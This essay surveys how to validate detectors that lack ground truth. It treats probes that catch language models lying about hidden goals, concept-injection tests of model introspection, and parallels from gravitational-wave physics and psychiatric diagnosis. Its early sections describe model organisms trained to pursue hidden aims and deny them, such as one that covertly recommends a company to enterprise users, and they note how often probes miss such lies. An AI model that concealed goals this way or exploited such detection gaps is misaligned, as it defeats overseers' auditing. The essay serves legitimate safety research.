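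The main new probe caught a median of 40% of the lies about hidden goals, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain goal, and the model denies it. If the probe flags the denial, the probability rises to 83%, which is a good reason to investigate. If the probe doesn't flag it, the probability falls only to 13%, which is still far too high to clear the model. Asking more questions would help only to the extent that the probe doesn't miss the same lie each time.

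The weak hope also largely avoids the circularity, because researchers only need to show that a model has a hidden behaviour and that the detector helps to find it, even if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general. Cooney and colleagues give two reasons to settle for the weak hope: developers mainly want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, and a model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it, in which case even a perfect lie detector would find nothing. Their case for the strong hope is that the most dangerous plans may need a model that knows its goal and pursues it across many conversations. A single harmful action could be a mistake that won't recur, but evidence that the model also holds a harmful goal suggests that it will try again.

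They conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach, and the newer probes don't change that conclusion. The model organisms are also an imperfect stand-in for the real danger. Their training imitates a system prompt, so they may still resemble models that are following instructions, whereas a real hidden aim could emerge at any stage of training and look different internally. The researchers also didn't train any of the model organisms to evade detectors.

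### Whether there is a definite belief to find

All of this assumes that the model has a belief one way or the other. Smith and colleagues note that people usually infer an animal's beliefs from what it does and what it wants. It is often unclear what a language model wants, if anything, and in a conversation it does little except talk. If it says opposite things in two contexts, there may be no action to show which one it believes.

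Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether "belief" is a useful description of these systems at all. They gave several models 500 cases in each of three areas. In one, for example, the model had to judge whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers and represented the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

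log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The researchers estimated α and β separately for each question and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If a model has a belief in this sense, the z inferred from some of its answers should predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions also changed more when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet.

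Smolin and Wilder found that a model's belief about a case was not entirely fixed. They had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. This supports the decision by Cooney and colleagues to look for the belief in the same response as the lie, since a belief inferred from a separate conversation might not be present when the model lies. The experiment used questions that the models had no reason to answer dishonestly, and their beliefs about their own aims could be less stable.

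Hollinsworth and colleagues built an eighth model whose belief seems to depend on one line of its system prompt. If the line says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to people who ask about renting computer chips, as it did in 158 of 159 test answers. If the line says that the user has a free account, the model never recommends Bird Labs. It tells both groups that it has no hidden goal. At a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model believes its denials to free users.

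The questions and the trained weights are the same for both groups, so the topic can't explain that difference. But the probe still tended to rank the denials to free users as more deceptive than the model's other honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. The probe may be reacting to a subject that featured heavily in training. Or the model may only partly lack the belief when talking to free users, so neither "lie" nor "honest" is quite the right label. The model's behaviour can't settle the question, because with these users it neither admits the goal nor acts on it.

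## Feeding a known signal into the detector

Researchers can test a detector by putting a known signal directly into a system at a moment they choose. They can then compare the detector's results on trials with and without the signal to estimate its sensitivity and false-alarm rate. They can be surer that the signal is present than they can with a belief trained into a language model, because they can't be sure the training has taken hold.

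These figures apply to natural signals only if natural and injected signals affect the detector in the same way, though they can differ in other respects. For example, canned smoke is a fair test of a smoke alarm if its particles affect the sensor as smoke from a fire would, even though nothing is burning. This similarity is harder to establish when nobody has ever recorded a natural signal.

### Weber's bars and the experimenters' regress

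Physicists were in that position around 1970, when Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that heavy objects produce when they accelerate, according to Einstein's theory. Weber used large metal bars that should vibrate when a wave passes. Six other experiments detected no waves.

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute. He described their predicament in 1975 and later named it the experimenters' regress, as Collins (2016) recalls in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*. It runs as follows:

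1. To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result.
3. Whether the correct result is "waves" or "no waves" is what they are trying to find out.

The builders of a new type of laser had no such problem, because everyone agreed that a working one would vaporise concrete.

Weber's critics tried to avoid the circularity by calibrating their detectors. They put acoustic pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Weber's method of analysis could not detect such pulses, whether he or his critics used it.

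Collins objects that a pulse only stands in for a wave. It is informative only if the bar responds to both in the same way, and nobody could check that without a real wave. On a Cardiff University page about this work, he argues that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting calibration with electrostatic forces. Weber could even have rejected tests with rotating weights, which disturb the bar by gravity, because the pull of a nearby object is not a wave.

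Allan Franklin, who studies the history and philosophy of physics experiments, replies that the critics had good reasons to trust their results. Weber suggested that real waves produced longer pulses than expected, and that his analysis was better at finding them. The critics therefore ran his analysis on their own data, searched separately for long pulses, and still found nothing. Weber had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings were made four hours apart. A wave would have reached both detectors almost at once, so these coincidences must have been false alarms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin adds that the case is unusual, because physicists can normally tell whether a surrogate signal is adequate.

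Franklin has the stronger case about Weber, whose analysis failed a test that it could have passed. But Collins is right that the pulses could not show that a bar responds to a pulse as it would to a wave. That assumption rests on the physics of bars and waves, and a calibration is only as good as that theory. In a joint chapter from 2016, Franklin and Collins still disagree about how the dispute ended. Collins mainly credits one critic's rhetoric, which persuaded others to blame Weber's experiment rather than their own, while Franklin mainly credits the accumulation of negative results.

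### LIGO's secret signal

The LIGO observatories in Washington State and Louisiana use lasers and mirrors to look for gravitational waves. Each has two long arms at right angles, and a passing wave changes their relative length. Physicists imitate a wave by moving a mirror. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* that a detector does not respond to a moved mirror exactly as it does to a wave, but they understand the difference well, and it matters only at high frequencies. Weber's critics made a similar argument for their pulses, but LIGO's physicists could state how much the imitation differs from a real wave.

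They also add simulated signals to the recorded data by computer. These "software injections" are easy to repeat many times, which gives good estimates of sensitivity, but they don't pass through the apparatus. The researchers move the mirrors to check that the software injections are realistic.

In 2010, LIGO and its European partner Virgo used an injection to test their scientists as well. About five people had permission to add signals secretly, and everyone else knew that there might be none, one or several. On 16 September a strong signal appeared, and after about half an hour's discussion the scientists on call asked robotic telescopes to look for its source. Six months of analysis followed. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the teams calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence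 about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient before learning that the signal had been injected.

The drill tested the whole chain, from the mirrors to the vote. But one success in one attempt is weak evidence of how often the chain works, since it is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5%. The 2010 report *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* describes an earlier drill in which a data-quality check vetoed the injected signal because it fell in a period of high seismic noise.

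Even with an injected signal, the supposed ground truth can be wrong. In the later drill, the analysts placed the source in the wrong part of the sky and thought it was two black holes, when the injection team had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star. These mistakes came from the injection software, which used an outdated model of the signal and contained a sign error. Once the analysts allowed for both problems, they recovered the right values.

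The unanimous vote also endorsed an injected imitation as a real wave. The scientists had ruled out noise, but a good imitation is designed to look like a wave in the detector. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two LIGO physicists, point out in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* that showing a signal isn't noise doesn't show that it is real. When LIGO recorded its first real wave in September 2015, they and their colleagues searched dozens of data channels for traces of an injection before they believed it.

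### Injecting a concept into a language model

Researchers can inject signals into language models too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own internal states. The detector here is the model's report, and the hidden property is what is active inside the model. The method has four steps:

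1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference, v, represents the concept.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, add the concept to the activations h at one layer, so that they become h + αv, where α is the strength of the injection. On control trials, add nothing.
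4. Have another model grade the answer. A hit has to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the concept. The report must also come before the model has written the word, because otherwise it might have noticed the concept by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, scored hits on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In one typical miss, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model answered that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. None of the standard Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also checked whether injections make the model answer yes regardless of the question, and found that they did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer is no.

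*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of trials and Llama in 32%, with no false alarms. However, Qwen had only 30 control trials, compared with 61,575 injection trials, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 9.5%.

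The models were much worse at naming the concept, which they did in at most 14% of trials. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Even the correct answers may not come from introspection, since injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

They also found a stronger tendency to answer yes than Lindsey had. With a strong injection at one layer, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias toward yes doesn't explain the whole effect at that layer. At many other layers, though, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one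 itself.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the reports in Gemma 3 27B to a circuit. Features in earlier layers respond to the injection and suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". This is good evidence that the injection causes the report through the model's internal processing. Removing a direction in the activations linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

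They interpret this as a hidden ability that refusal had suppressed. The second pair of rates gives a d′ (the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory) of about 1.8. The original model would have the same d′ if its true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, a rate so low that a few hundred control trials would probably produce no false alarms. Removing refusal may therefore have made the model more likely to say yes with or without a signal, without making it more sensitive.

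### What the model notices

In Lindsey's injection trials, someone has altered the model's activations, and the model is also in an unusual state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated these conditions by adding a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed Lindsey's version of the test, often reported an injection in these trials too. They still couldn't tell the altered prompt from an injection when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer.

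Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They concede that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where an unusual one came from, so their result doesn't show that the models lack introspection. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. In a separate experiment, Lindsey injected a concept into those models while they read a sentence. The models could name the concept and still repeat the sentence word for word, so they have some ability to distinguish an injected concept from the text they read.

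An injection that continues during the answer may also confound the test by pushing the model directly towards certain words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this by injecting the concept only during the first turn of the conversation, and still finds a signal. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) checks whether its test is sensitive enough to find introspection by first running it on a model trained to notice injections, which scored a d′ of 5.15. If an ordinary model then scores near zero, an insensitive test is unlikely to be the reason.

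Concept injection therefore shows only that some models' reports depend on changes inside them. It doesn't show how well those models report states that arise naturally. LIGO's physicists can calculate how the effect of pushing a mirror differs from that of a gravitational wave, but nobody can yet do the same for an injected concept and one the model is already using. If models detect injections because they are out of place, they could miss most of their ordinary states, including an aim that fits in with the rest of their processing. Lindsey acknowledges that the setting is unnatural and that the results may not carry over to natural ones.

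The experiments provide even less evidence about experience. Opus 4.1 sometimes added that an injected thought felt intense or intrusive. Lindsey could check the word "bread" against what he had injected, but he had nothing to check the feeling against, and he says such details may be invented. To validate reports of experience in this way, researchers would have to inject an experience and know that they had done so.

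### Using deception features to vouch for reports of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) tried to find out whether such reports are sincere. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious, while turning up or down features in its activations whose labels referred to deception and role-play. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler components.

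The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials when role-play features were suppressed, and in 16% when they were amplified. If the claims were role-play, amplifying these features should have made the claims more common. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies having experiences.

This argument uses one detector, the labelled features, to validate another, the model's reports. To check the features, the researchers made the same changes while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 44% with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. This check could have failed, because the true answers are known. But a model can repeat a misconception without lying, and amplification could have caused the gap by damaging the model, even if suppression did not make it more honest.

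The features may also track something other than deception. Developers train many models to deny being conscious, so suppressing the features might weaken that trained response. Some lie-detecting probes similarly turned out to respond to disobedience. Berg and colleagues found that the same changes did not make the model more willing to produce violent or sexual content, for example, and did not produce claims of experience after other prompts. This is evidence against a general loosening of the model's training, but they accept that a partial effect remains possible.

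Even a perfect lie detector could not establish that a model is conscious, because a model that learned to describe itself from human writing could sincerely say that it is and be wrong. Berg and colleagues recognise that a model might imitate human self-descriptions without representing this as role-play, in which case suppressing role-play would not remove the claims. Their experiment did not support the simple role-play explanation, though it could have. This result is evidence about how the claims arise, but it can't validate them as reports of experience.

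### Simulated data for a borrowed test

Researchers can inject a known signal into the statistical part of a consciousness test, which avoids the question of whether the subject has experiences. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) does this for a test based on global workspace theory. The theory implies that a faint sound either becomes available for report and use or does not, so brain responses to the same faint sound should fall into two groups instead of varying smoothly. In a language model, the number of clues a text gives about an unnamed concept replaces the loudness of the sound.

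The audit fits a smooth model and a two-state model to part of the data, then measures how well each predicts the rest. The score is the difference between the two models' average log probabilities for the held-back responses. It does not depend on the units, so it works for both microvolts and activations. A difference of 0.1 means that one model typically assigned about 11% more probability to each of those responses. Van Rooyen then runs the whole test on simulated data, for which the right verdict is known.

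The test used the statistical models from the human study unchanged, and it wrongly found two states in 989 of 12,000 datasets that varied smoothly. About two thirds of these errors came from one of the twelve settings, where the test was wrong on 651 of 1,000 datasets. Those models assume every item has the same threshold, but thresholds differ between concepts. If half the concepts become recognisable after about two clues and half after about six, then at four clues the first half produce high responses and the second half low ones. This looks like two states even though the response to each concept rises smoothly as clues are added.

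An adapted version never falsely reported two states on the same 12,000 datasets, and it detected them in 599 of 600 datasets that had them, though those 600 were easy cases. Its uncertainty intervals were too narrow at six of the twelve smooth settings, so van Rooyen does not yet consider it fit for a confirmatory study. The overall error rates also depend on which settings he chose to simulate.

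Koch's doubts about transferring indicators of consciousness to AI apply fully to the adapted test. Van Rooyen says the audit measures how often the verdict is wrong about the shape of the data, but can't show what a two-state verdict means. The audit uses simulated numbers in place of measurements from a language model, much as LIGO's software injections add a signal to the data without moving the mirrors. LIGO can also move the mirrors to check its simulations. An equivalent check here would require a language model in which researchers knew, independently of the test, whether a piece of information had become available for report and use.

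## Validating psychiatric diagnoses by agreement, follow-up and correlates

Psychiatrists have no equivalent of an injected signal, because they can't give a volunteer schizophrenia to see whether an interview detects it. Instead, they look for indirect support by checking whether different clinicians reach the same diagnosis, whether it still fits months or years later, and whether the people who receive it are alike in ways the interview didn't cover, such as having relatives with the same illness.

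### How far clinicians agree

Two clinicians who assigned diagnoses at random would sometimes agree, so researchers measure agreement with kappa, which subtracts the part expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30. They both diagnose it in 20 patients and both rule it out in 60, so they agree on 80%. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. With a rare disorder, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is larger. If each clinician diagnoses 5 of the 100 patients and 2 of those diagnoses are for the same patients, they agree on 94% of patients, but kappa is 0.37.

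The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which defines disorders mainly by their symptoms and how long those symptoms last. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) tested draft criteria for the fifth edition at eleven academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The table gives some of the results for adults.

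| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Kappa at individual sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mostly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site only |
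| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (a proposed diagnosis) | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

Regier and colleagues called values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter to the journal that had published this scale, objected that other doctors are stricter, and cited a study of children's skin lesions that described values of 0.39 to 0.43 as poor. In the 1970s, psychiatric researchers accepted only values above 0.7. Only one of the 23 diagnoses in the trials would meet that standard.

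The trials for the third edition, DSM-III, had reported 0.81 for schizophrenia, but that doesn't mean clinicians have become worse at diagnosing it. Many of the diagnostic groups in the earlier trials had fewer than six patients, and for a third of patients both clinicians rated the same interview. Regier's team included patients with several disorders at once, which lowers agreement. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems in a patient, and another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, they agree on only one diagnosis out of four.

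Clinicians agree more when they follow a fixed set of questions. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) combined 46 studies in which patients took such an interview twice. Kappa averaged 0.65 for mental disorders other than substance use, and 0.55 for schizophrenia and related psychoses.

### Why two raters can agree and both be wrong

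If two clinicians contradict each other about a patient who hasn't changed, at least one of them is wrong, so low agreement is evidence against a diagnosis. High agreement is much weaker evidence for it.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have schizophrenia, and that two clinicians trained at the same hospital both diagnose it in anyone who hallucinates. Each diagnoses 200 patients, of whom only 60 have schizophrenia, and 190 patients get the diagnosis from both. Their kappa is 0.94, although they miss 40% of the people with the illness and 70% of their diagnoses are wrong. In a second pair, each clinician detects 80% of the cases and wrongly diagnoses 10% of the other patients, and their errors are unrelated. This pair misses fewer cases and makes fewer wrong diagnoses, but its kappa is only 0.31.

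Something like this seems to have happened on a large scale. Around 1970, the US–UK Diagnostic Project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones. After watching one videotaped interview, 69% of the Americans and 2% of the British diagnosed it. The British psychiatrists almost all agreed, but that does not mean they were right, because their shared training would have led them to agree even if they were wrong.

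Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, found similar patterns among 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Each doctor diagnosed up to two of nine written cases. Two doctors with the same case agreed about 55% of the time, or 0.48 on a chance-corrected scale like kappa. Experienced doctors did not agree significantly more than beginners. The researchers wrote the first case to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, but 41% of the doctors who diagnosed it chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Two random doctors would therefore be more likely to agree on obsessive–compulsive disorder (about 17% of pairs) than on schizophrenia (about 14%).

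Senior psychiatrists chose the study's reference diagnoses by consensus, and Boberg and colleagues treat these as informed points of comparison rather than ground truth. The 41% of doctors counted as mistaken are therefore known only to have disagreed with another group of psychiatrists, though that group had time to check the case against the criteria.

### Experts with all the data

In 1983 Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, proposed a better reference standard for testing diagnostic interviews. He called it LEAD, for "longitudinal, expert, all data". Experienced clinicians follow a patient over time, collect information from the patient, relatives, staff and records, and agree on a diagnosis. Researchers score the interview against this diagnosis.

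If "all data" includes the interview under test, the result is another case of incorporation bias. Suppose the interview gives the right yes-or-no answer for 70% of patients, and a panel working without it is right for 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the two agree on 62% of patients (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the panel sees the interview's result and adopts it for a random 40% of patients, agreement rises to 77%, and the interview appears more accurate than it is.

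The remedy is to hide that one result from the panel. Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *The LEADING guideline*, describe a study of an interview for children and adolescents in which five child psychiatrists followed the patients for at least three months and saw everything except the interview's diagnoses. The guideline asks researchers to report whether their experts had access to the measure under test. Eijsbroek and colleagues checked 30 recent studies that used expert panels and found that most reported this, but most did not report how well the experts agreed with one another.

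Blinding doesn't remove errors that the panel and the interview share. Both usually apply the same DSM criteria, so a flaw in the criteria affects both. A patient who conceals hallucinations from the interviewer may also conceal them from the panel, although that is harder over three months and when a relative is willing to talk.

Follow-up also helps because some illnesses are hard to tell apart at first. *Diagnostic Shifts During the Decade Following First Admission for Psychosis* reports that patients can still be misclassified more than two years after their first hospital stay, and recommends reassessing them at every follow-up. But a diagnosis may change because the first clinician was wrong, because the illness developed into something else, or because the second clinician read the same symptoms differently.

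### A network of expected relations

Psychologists also had no unquestioned standard for tests of anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking test scores against the predictions of a theory instead of looking for such a standard. A theory of anxiety, for example, predicts how anxious people will behave, what will make them more anxious and which other traits they will tend to have. Cronbach and Meehl called such a system of linked laws a nomological network. Scores that fit these predictions support both the test and the theory.

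In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly a painful shock disrupts a person's thinking (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition would not explain this pattern, so the anxiety interpretation becomes more credible, even though none of the comparisons measures anxiety perfectly.

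Cronbach and Meehl described this as lifting oneself by one's bootstraps, and thought it legitimate. Psychologists first accepted Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores tended to match teachers' judgements. Once other evidence supported the test, they trusted it over the teachers. If three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgement.

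This flexibility is also the method's weakness. When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test doesn't measure the property, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. A researcher could defend any test by always choosing one of the last two. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require anyone who changes the theory to collect fresh data before relying on it again.

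This safeguard matters most when a theory is vague. Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale that psychologists built from patients diagnosed as psychopathic. High scorers later turned out to include hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl note that clinicians familiar with the scale would have predicted all these results, and they count the results in the scale's favour. But if clinicians could have explained low scores among actors just as easily, the actors' high scores would be poor evidence for the scale.

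### The trait-method grid

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this idea into a procedure. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* presents it as a method researchers could use in practice, unlike the nomological network. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one grid. The invented figures below are for depression and anxiety, each measured by a patient questionnaire and by a relative's rating.

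| | Depression, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire | Depression, relative | Anxiety, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Depression, questionnaire** | 0.90 | | | |
| **Anxiety, questionnaire** | 0.70 | 0.88 | | |
| **Depression, relative** | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.85 | |
| **Anxiety, relative** | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

The diagonal shows each measure's reliability, or how consistent it is with itself, which should be high according to Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Two methods of measuring the same trait should also agree, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. Here they correlate 0.45 for depression and 0.42 for anxiety, which might seem satisfactory if considered alone.

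The rest of the grid is less encouraging. The depression and anxiety questionnaires correlate 0.70, although they are supposed to measure different things. A patient's score on the depression questionnaire predicts their score on the anxiety questionnaire much better than it predicts a relative's rating of their depression. The measures lack discriminant validity, meaning they don't separate one trait from another. Some people may complain more than others on any questionnaire. But even when both trait and method differ, the correlations are 0.36 and 0.38, so little of the agreement about depression is specific to depression. The rest may come from general distress, or the two conditions may really tend to occur together.

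The grid exposes shared error only if the methods fail for different reasons. A relative who knows only what the patient tells them therefore doesn't count as a second method. Researchers studying AI lie detection have tested discriminant validity without using the full grid. For example, von Klinski and colleagues checked whether probes for lying were responding to disobedience.

### Five kinds of evidence for a diagnosis

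Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, two psychiatrists in St. Louis, set out in 1970 what a network of evidence for a psychiatric diagnosis should contain:

1. **Clinical description.** Patients share a recognisable set of symptoms, and perhaps a typical age or trigger.
2. **Laboratory studies.** Chemical, anatomical or psychological tests give similar results in these patients.
3. **Delimitation from other disorders.** Explicit criteria keep out people with similar symptoms but a different illness.
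4. **Follow-up.** The patients' later course is similar, and they don't turn out to have something else.
5. **Family study.** The same disorder is more common among their close relatives.

Robins and Guze tried the scheme on schizophrenia. Some patients with that diagnosis recovered well, and their relatives had depression or mania more often than schizophrenia. Robins and Guze concluded that these patients had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. The argument would have failed if the families of patients who recovered had resembled the families of those who didn't. According to *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, both DSM-III and DSM-IV adopted Robins and Guze's strategy. Later lists of criteria add response to treatment.

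### When the evidence draws different boundaries

Course and family history agreed in that case, but they often conflict. A diagnosis of schizophrenia better predicts a poor outcome when it is defined narrowly and requires a long illness, as in the DSM, which sets a minimum of six months. Family studies support a wider category. Relatives of people with schizophrenia have higher rates of schizotypal personality disorder, which involves odd beliefs and social withdrawal, usually without full psychosis. In a study of more than two million Swedish families, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2009) found that these relatives also have higher rates of bipolar disorder. Treatment response suggests another boundary, because antipsychotic drugs also work in mania.

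Treatment response is probably the weakest of these guides. Paracetamol lowers fever in both influenza and malaria, though they are different diseases. Course is more informative, but the six-month rule makes it partly circular. A definition that excludes people who recover within six months selects patients who do badly, so their poor outcome is weak evidence that the definition has identified a distinct illness. Family history doesn't have this problem as long as the diagnostic criteria don't mention relatives and whoever assesses the relatives doesn't know the patient's diagnosis.

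The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler argued in 1990 that data alone can't settle which kind of evidence should take priority when different kinds conflict. A geneticist and a doctor planning long-term care could look at identical results and reasonably prefer different definitions of a disorder. That seems right if the only aim is to choose a definition. But if one underlying process explained why the course of an illness and family history diverge, psychiatrists would have a reason to base the category on that process.

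### Whether the property has to cause the score

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden objected to this approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They hold that a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. On their view, correlations with other things are neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. If taller people were always heavier, a bathroom scale's readings would correlate perfectly with height and fit every prediction about height, but the scale would still measure weight.

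This account of validity is clear, and it explains why a detector that tracks a confound isn't valid however well it scores. Defenders of Cronbach and Meehl can reply that it does little to help researchers find out whether a test meets the condition. Nobody can observe depression causing someone to answer "yes" to a question about sleep, so researchers still have to derive predictions and test them. Borsboom and colleagues accept the distinction between validity, which is a fact about the test, and validation, which is the work of finding out whether the test is valid. They advise studying how people arrive at their answers as well as what the answers correlate with.

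Their definition also raises a problem for psychiatry, which Borsboom has since developed. Perhaps no single property causes the symptoms of depression. Poor sleep may cause tiredness, which may make it hard to concentrate, and failing at work may then cause low mood and more poor sleep. The symptoms would occur together because they cause one another. An interview could then measure each symptom accurately, but there would be no separate state of depression for it to detect.

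### General paresis

One psychiatric diagnosis, general paresis, did turn out to have a single cause. In the nineteenth century, asylums in Europe and America held many patients with the condition. They typically had delusions of wealth or power, slurred speech and a changed personality, then became demented and paralysed, and died within a few years. Doctors suspected syphilis, but many patients denied ever having had it, and other proposed causes included drink, overwork and heredity.

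The evidence came in stages from outside psychiatry. In 1906 August von Wassermann and colleagues published a blood test for syphilis. Most patients with general paresis tested positive, including many with no known history of infection, and so did most samples of their spinal fluid. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore examined 70 brains from patients who had died of paresis. They found the bacterium that causes syphilis in only a minority, but its location matched the damage. Penicillin, which kills the bacterium, later stopped the disease from progressing in many patients and made it rare.

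Several circumstances made this possible. The symptoms and fatal course were distinctive enough for doctors to assemble a group in which most patients had the same disease, despite some wrong diagnoses. The blood test did not depend on those diagnoses, because researchers could check it on people with visible signs of syphilis elsewhere in the body, so it could have come out negative in paresis. Finding the bacteria then established the causal link that Borsboom and colleagues ask for. A blood test alone could not do this, since many people with syphilis never develop paresis.

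The original category only had to be accurate enough to lead researchers to the cause, which doctors could then use to correct the category. A patient with delusions of grandeur but no sign of infection had some other illness, while a patient whose only symptom was forgetfulness might have paresis.

For decades, many psychiatrists hoped that schizophrenia would follow. It hasn't, perhaps because nobody has looked in the right place or because it has no single cause. Doctors have, however, reclassified a few patients in the same way. In 2007 Josep Dalmau and colleagues described an inflammation of the brain in which antibodies attack a receptor on nerve cells. It can begin with hallucinations and paranoia, and doctors can now test for the antibodies and treat the disease.

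### The ceiling on biomarkers trained on diagnoses

Most research on biomarkers, which are measurable biological signs of a disorder, uses the diagnosis to judge the biomarker, rather than the reverse. For example, researchers collect brain scans from people with and without a diagnosis and train software to predict the diagnosis from the scans. Errors in the diagnoses then limit how accurate a biomarker can appear.

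The limit follows from kappa under simple assumptions. Suppose half of the people in a study have the disorder, each clinician is right with probability *a* whether or not the disorder is present, and their errors are independent. Then

κ = (2*a* − 1)²

With the field-trial kappa of 0.28 for depression, *a* is about 0.76. A brain scan that detected depression perfectly would therefore match a single clinician's diagnosis in only 76% of people. With a kappa of 0.65, the average for structured interviews, this ceiling is about 90%. A test that scored above the ceiling would have to reproduce some of the clinicians' mistakes. If clinicians make the same errors, kappa overstates their accuracy and the true ceiling is lower. Latent class models, which estimate error rates from patterns of agreement, need a similar assumption about independence.

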